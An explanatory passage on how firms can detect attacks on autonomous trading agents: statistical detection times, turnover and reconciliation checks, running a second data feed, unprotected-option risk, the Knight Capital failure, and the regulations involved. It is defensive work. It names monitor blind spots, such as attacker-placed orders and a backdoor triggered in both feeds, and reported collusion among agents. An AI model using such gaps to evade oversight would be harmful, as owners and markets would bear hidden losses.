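Suppose that daily net worth has a standard deviation of 1,500 dollars in both the clean and the attacked runs, and that the differences between the 36 pairs have a standard deviation of 900 dollars. The average loss of 600 dollars then has a standard error of 900 / √36 = 150 dollars, so it is four standard errors from zero. If the researcher ignored the pairing, the standard error would be about 354 dollars, and the same loss could be mistaken for chance.

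## What to watch in a live trading system

In the invented example that ended the last section, the attack cost the agent 600 dollars a day. Researchers could measure that loss because they had a clean run to compare with each attacked day. The owner of a live system would see only that the account ended the day at 99,900 dollars, 600 dollars below its usual average. Daily results had a standard deviation of 1,500 dollars, so a result at least this bad would occur on about one day in three even without an attack.

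### Why a live loss is hard to explain

An attack, a software fault and bad luck can all produce the same loss. To tell them apart, a firm can try to reconstruct how the agent would have traded without an attack by rerunning it on the day's market data. The firm needs an independent copy of that data, because a recording of false data would only reproduce the attacked decisions. If the attacker placed orders, even an accurate recording is not enough, because those orders affected the recorded prices.

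The agent's past results are an imperfect baseline. Faghan and colleagues point out that firms may retrain their agents frequently, so last year's profit may have come from a different version of the agent. They add that small errors in a system's many components can combine into a large one, and that competition can keep firms from benchmarking their models.

Other firms' agents are another possible cause of a sudden loss. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). If many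 agents sell on the same news, each owner may see a sudden loss even though nobody attacked. Comparing results with other traders would help identify such an event but could not rule out an attack, because false data from a shared supplier could mislead them all.

### How long profit takes to reveal an attack

Suppose a firm knows its agent's normal average daily return, and daily returns are independent with a standard deviation σ of 1%. The firm averages returns over n days and raises an alarm if the average is too low. The standard error of that average is σ/√n.

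In a one-sided 5% test, the alarm threshold lies 1.645 standard errors below the normal average, so that chance alone triggers it in 5% of tests. For the test to catch an attack 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the attacked average must lie another 0.842 standard errors below the threshold. If the attack costs δ a day, the number of days needed is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / δ)²

An attack that costs the account 0.1% a day takes about 618 trading days, or almost two and a half years, to detect. By then the account would be 46% smaller than it would have been without the attack. An attack that costs 1% a day takes about six days to detect, and the account loses about 6% in that time.

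These figures are optimistic because no firm knows its agent's normal return exactly. If the firm estimates it from m earlier days without an attack, the requirement becomes

1/n + 1/m = 1/618

If the firm estimated its normal profit from 1,000 earlier days, it would need about 1,620 days of monitoring to detect the loss of 0.1% a day. With 618 earlier days or fewer, no amount of monitoring would be enough, because the estimate would be too uncertain.

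Repeating the test also produces false alarms. A firm that ran the six-day test on each new block of six trading days would run it 42 times a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get about two false alarms in that time.

### Signals that can arrive sooner

Attacks are slow to show up in profit because market movements obscure the loss. Other signals are less noisy, but each detects only some kinds of attack.

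| Signal | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Changes in whatever the reward formula counts | Losses that the formula leaves out |
| Net worth, checked against the broker's records | False account records and unknown trades | Bad trades that both sides recorded correctly |
| Drawdown | Large, fast losses | Slow losses and risks that have not yet caused a loss |
| Turnover and costs | Unnecessary trading and worse prices | A few bad trades of ordinary size |
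| Agreement between data feeds | False or delayed data in one feed | Orders placed in the market and errors in a shared source |
| Action on a second copy of the data | False data that changes a decision | Orders placed in the market and faults inside the agent |

Total reward is the weakest of these measures for judging financial damage, as Faghan and colleagues warned, but comparing it with net worth can be useful. If reward rises while net worth falls, the agent may be holding an unrealised loss, or the program may be recording reward incorrectly.

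Checking net worth against the broker's records takes little time and does not depend on the market. It would have quickly exposed the false records of holdings in *TradeTrap*. The firm should compare individual positions as well as the total, because errors in two positions can cancel out in the total.

A drawdown alarm needs a threshold, and ordinary volatility would set off a low one too often. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, an agent that breaks even on average will have a maximum drawdown of roughly 17% in a typical year, even without an attack. A 10% threshold would trigger in most years. A 30% threshold would rarely give a false alarm, but nobody would react until the account had fallen 30% from its peak.

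Turnover can reveal an attack much sooner than profit can. Suppose an agent's daily turnover is normally 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an attack raises it to 0.60. At the 0.25% trading cost in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the extra trading costs 0.1% of the account a day. That loss would take 618 days to show up in profit, but turnover is eight standard deviations above normal on the first day. Real news can also raise turnover in a burst, so a jump is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

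A firm should also check the cost of each trade separately, by comparing the price it paid with the price when the agent decided to trade. This can reveal the kind of harm an attacker causes by placing orders, without changing any of the agent's decisions. Ordinary price moves between the decision and the trade also affect the difference, so the firm has to average it over many trades.

### Running the agent on a second copy of the data

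Two feeds from different suppliers rarely match exactly, because one may arrive slightly later or round prices differently. The firm has to tolerate small differences, but some of these may be enough to change the agent's action. The firm can test this by running a copy of the agent on the second feed without letting the copy trade.

Both copies need the same network weights, the same random numbers and the same record of cash and holdings, preferably the broker's. The result is the closest a live system can get to measuring the action-change rate, although the second feed may also contain errors.

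Suppose the agent makes 250 decisions a day and harmless differences between the feeds change 1% of them, or 2.5 a day on average. If these changes are independent, the chance of ten or more in a day is about 1 in 4,000. A firm that set its alarm at ten would have a false alarm about once in 16 years of trading. But harmless changes probably come in clusters, for example when one feed is slow, so the firm should set the threshold from its own records.

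The copy can also keep a simulated account, which the firm can compare with the real one to reduce the noise in profit. Most market movements affect both accounts, and these cancel when the firm subtracts one return from the other. If the difference has a daily standard deviation of 0.2% instead of 1%, detecting a loss of 0.1% a day takes about 25 days instead of 618. The simulated account has to include realistic trading costs, or the real one will always seem to be under attack.

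This comparison cannot detect an attacker who places orders, because both feeds accurately show the distorted market. It would also miss a backdoor whose trigger appeared in both feeds, since both copies of the agent would take the attacker's chosen action.

### Risk that has not yet become a loss

An account's net worth can stay the same while the amount it could lose grows enormously, for example when it sells put options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. The seller receives a payment and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer uses that right.

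*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives an example in which an agent sells a put with a strike of $100, buys another with a strike of $95 as protection, and receives a net $1 per share. However far the share price falls, the agent can lose at most (5 − 1) × 100 = $400 per contract. Without the protective put, it can lose up to (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

The table applies their figures to several share prices on the final date.

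| Share price | Result with protection | Result without protection |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The results differ only if the share price ends below 95 dollars. The example is slightly simplified, because an agent that skipped the protective put would also save its cost. If the put cost two dollars per share, the largest loss would be 9,700 dollars.

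When the agent sells the unprotected put, it receives about as much cash as the option it now owes is worth, so its net worth barely changes. There is no drawdown, and turnover is lower than normal because the agent made one trade instead of two. But an account with $100,000 that sold ten of these puts could lose $99,000, compared with $4,000 if it had also bought the protection. Selling a call option, which gives its buyer the right to buy shares, is even riskier if the seller has no shares or other protection, because a share price has no upper limit.

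Professional managers have made the same mistake without an attacker. Wang and Saxena describe a fund that sold unprotected options on natural gas. After the gas price jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that they had lost their balances and might owe their broker more money.

A firm can calculate the largest possible loss at expiry exactly from its list of positions, without waiting for the price to move. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers do this before accepting an agent's order, both for the whole order and for each option in it. Checking each option matters because the position is left unprotected if the sale goes through without the purchase.

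Few systems have this safeguard. Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems built for language models, of which 22 could place orders:

| Safeguard enforced outside the model | Systems |
|---|---|
| Limit checked before the order goes out | 10 of 22 |
| Monitoring with a switch that stops trading | 5 of 22 |
| Largest possible loss calculated and limited | 4 of 22 |
| Market data compared with another source | 0 of 26 |

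A limit on order size does not cap losses, because selling even one unprotected call can lead to an unlimited loss. Four of the 13 systems that could reach an unlimited loss had an order-size limit. Stopping the agent leaves any unprotected call in the account, so someone still has to close the position or buy protection.

Wang and Saxena scored the systems from public code and documents, so they would have counted any safeguard a firm kept private as missing. They did not attack the systems, and the 9,900 dollars comes from the terms of the options, not from an observed loss.

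### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A firm can be slow to react to a fault even when the warning signs are obvious, as the US broker Knight Capital was. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the SEC, the US securities regulator.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained old code that no longer detected when an order had been filled. When trading opened on August 1, that server kept sending new orders for 212 customer orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

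Starting at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff the first warnings, 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

At the open, senior staff at Knight saw large positions build up in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars. But the monitoring program did not display the limits, raise alarms or block new orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also could not quickly tell where the positions had come from. Knight had automatic shutdowns based on profit and loss, but only for certain strategies of one trading group.

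The choice of risk measure also mattered. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion in others. The total was $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit, but the difference was only $350 million. A person who looked only at the difference would have missed about 95% of the exposure.

The system kept trading while staff searched for the cause. One attempted repair spread the fault to the seven servers that were working correctly by removing the new software from them. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The account was far above its limit, which was reason enough to stop trading even before staff knew whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

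A simpler check, comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it, would have caught the problem earlier. The SEC notes that Knight had no adequate control for this. Knight also had a warning about data the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data to set live prices and lost almost $7.5 million. It then added a check of the test data to a checklist but still had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data.

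Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What the rules require firms to watch

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to US brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. Before an order goes out, their controls must check:

- whether it would take a customer or the firm above a preset credit or capital limit
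- whether its price or size looks like an error, on its own or together with other recent orders
- whether it duplicates another order

The firm must also review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule covers orders and exposure more directly than the data behind a decision, so a mistaken purchase would pass all three checks if it were of ordinary size, at the market price and within the capital limit.

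In the European Union, a regulation called RTS 6 governs firms that use trading algorithms. Its original text, adopted in 2016, requires checks on the price, value and volume of each order, and a limit on the number of messages sent to an exchange. Firms must monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. They must also monitor their market and credit exposure and compare their own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers, clearing firms and data providers. Comparing these records is similar to checking net worth against the broker's records.

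The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators on April 17, 2026, replaced the guidance that had applied to US banks since 2011. It recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, look for persistent deviations from thresholds they have set, and monitor whether changes in markets or data have made the model less reliable. Each bank chooses its own measures, so it could follow the guidance using total reward, net worth or both.

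The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. A footnote excludes generative and "agentic" AI because they are new and changing rapidly, but keeps other AI models in scope. It does not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether a reinforcement learning agent that places its own orders is covered. Banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for systems outside the guidance's scope.

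None of these three texts specifically requires a firm to run its agent on a second copy of the data. A firm that wants to know whether false data changed a decision would have to add that test itself.

Human approval is also an incomplete safeguard. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. People may still be held responsible for what the agents do. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would have to answer for AI agents they might not fully understand.

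A person who approves every order can still miss the danger if the screen shows only the trade and the payment it brings in. In Wang and Saxena's study, two brokers' systems required the customer to approve each order but could still expose the customer to an unlimited loss. The study recommends that the broker calculate the largest possible loss itself and show it to the customer through a channel the agent cannot control.
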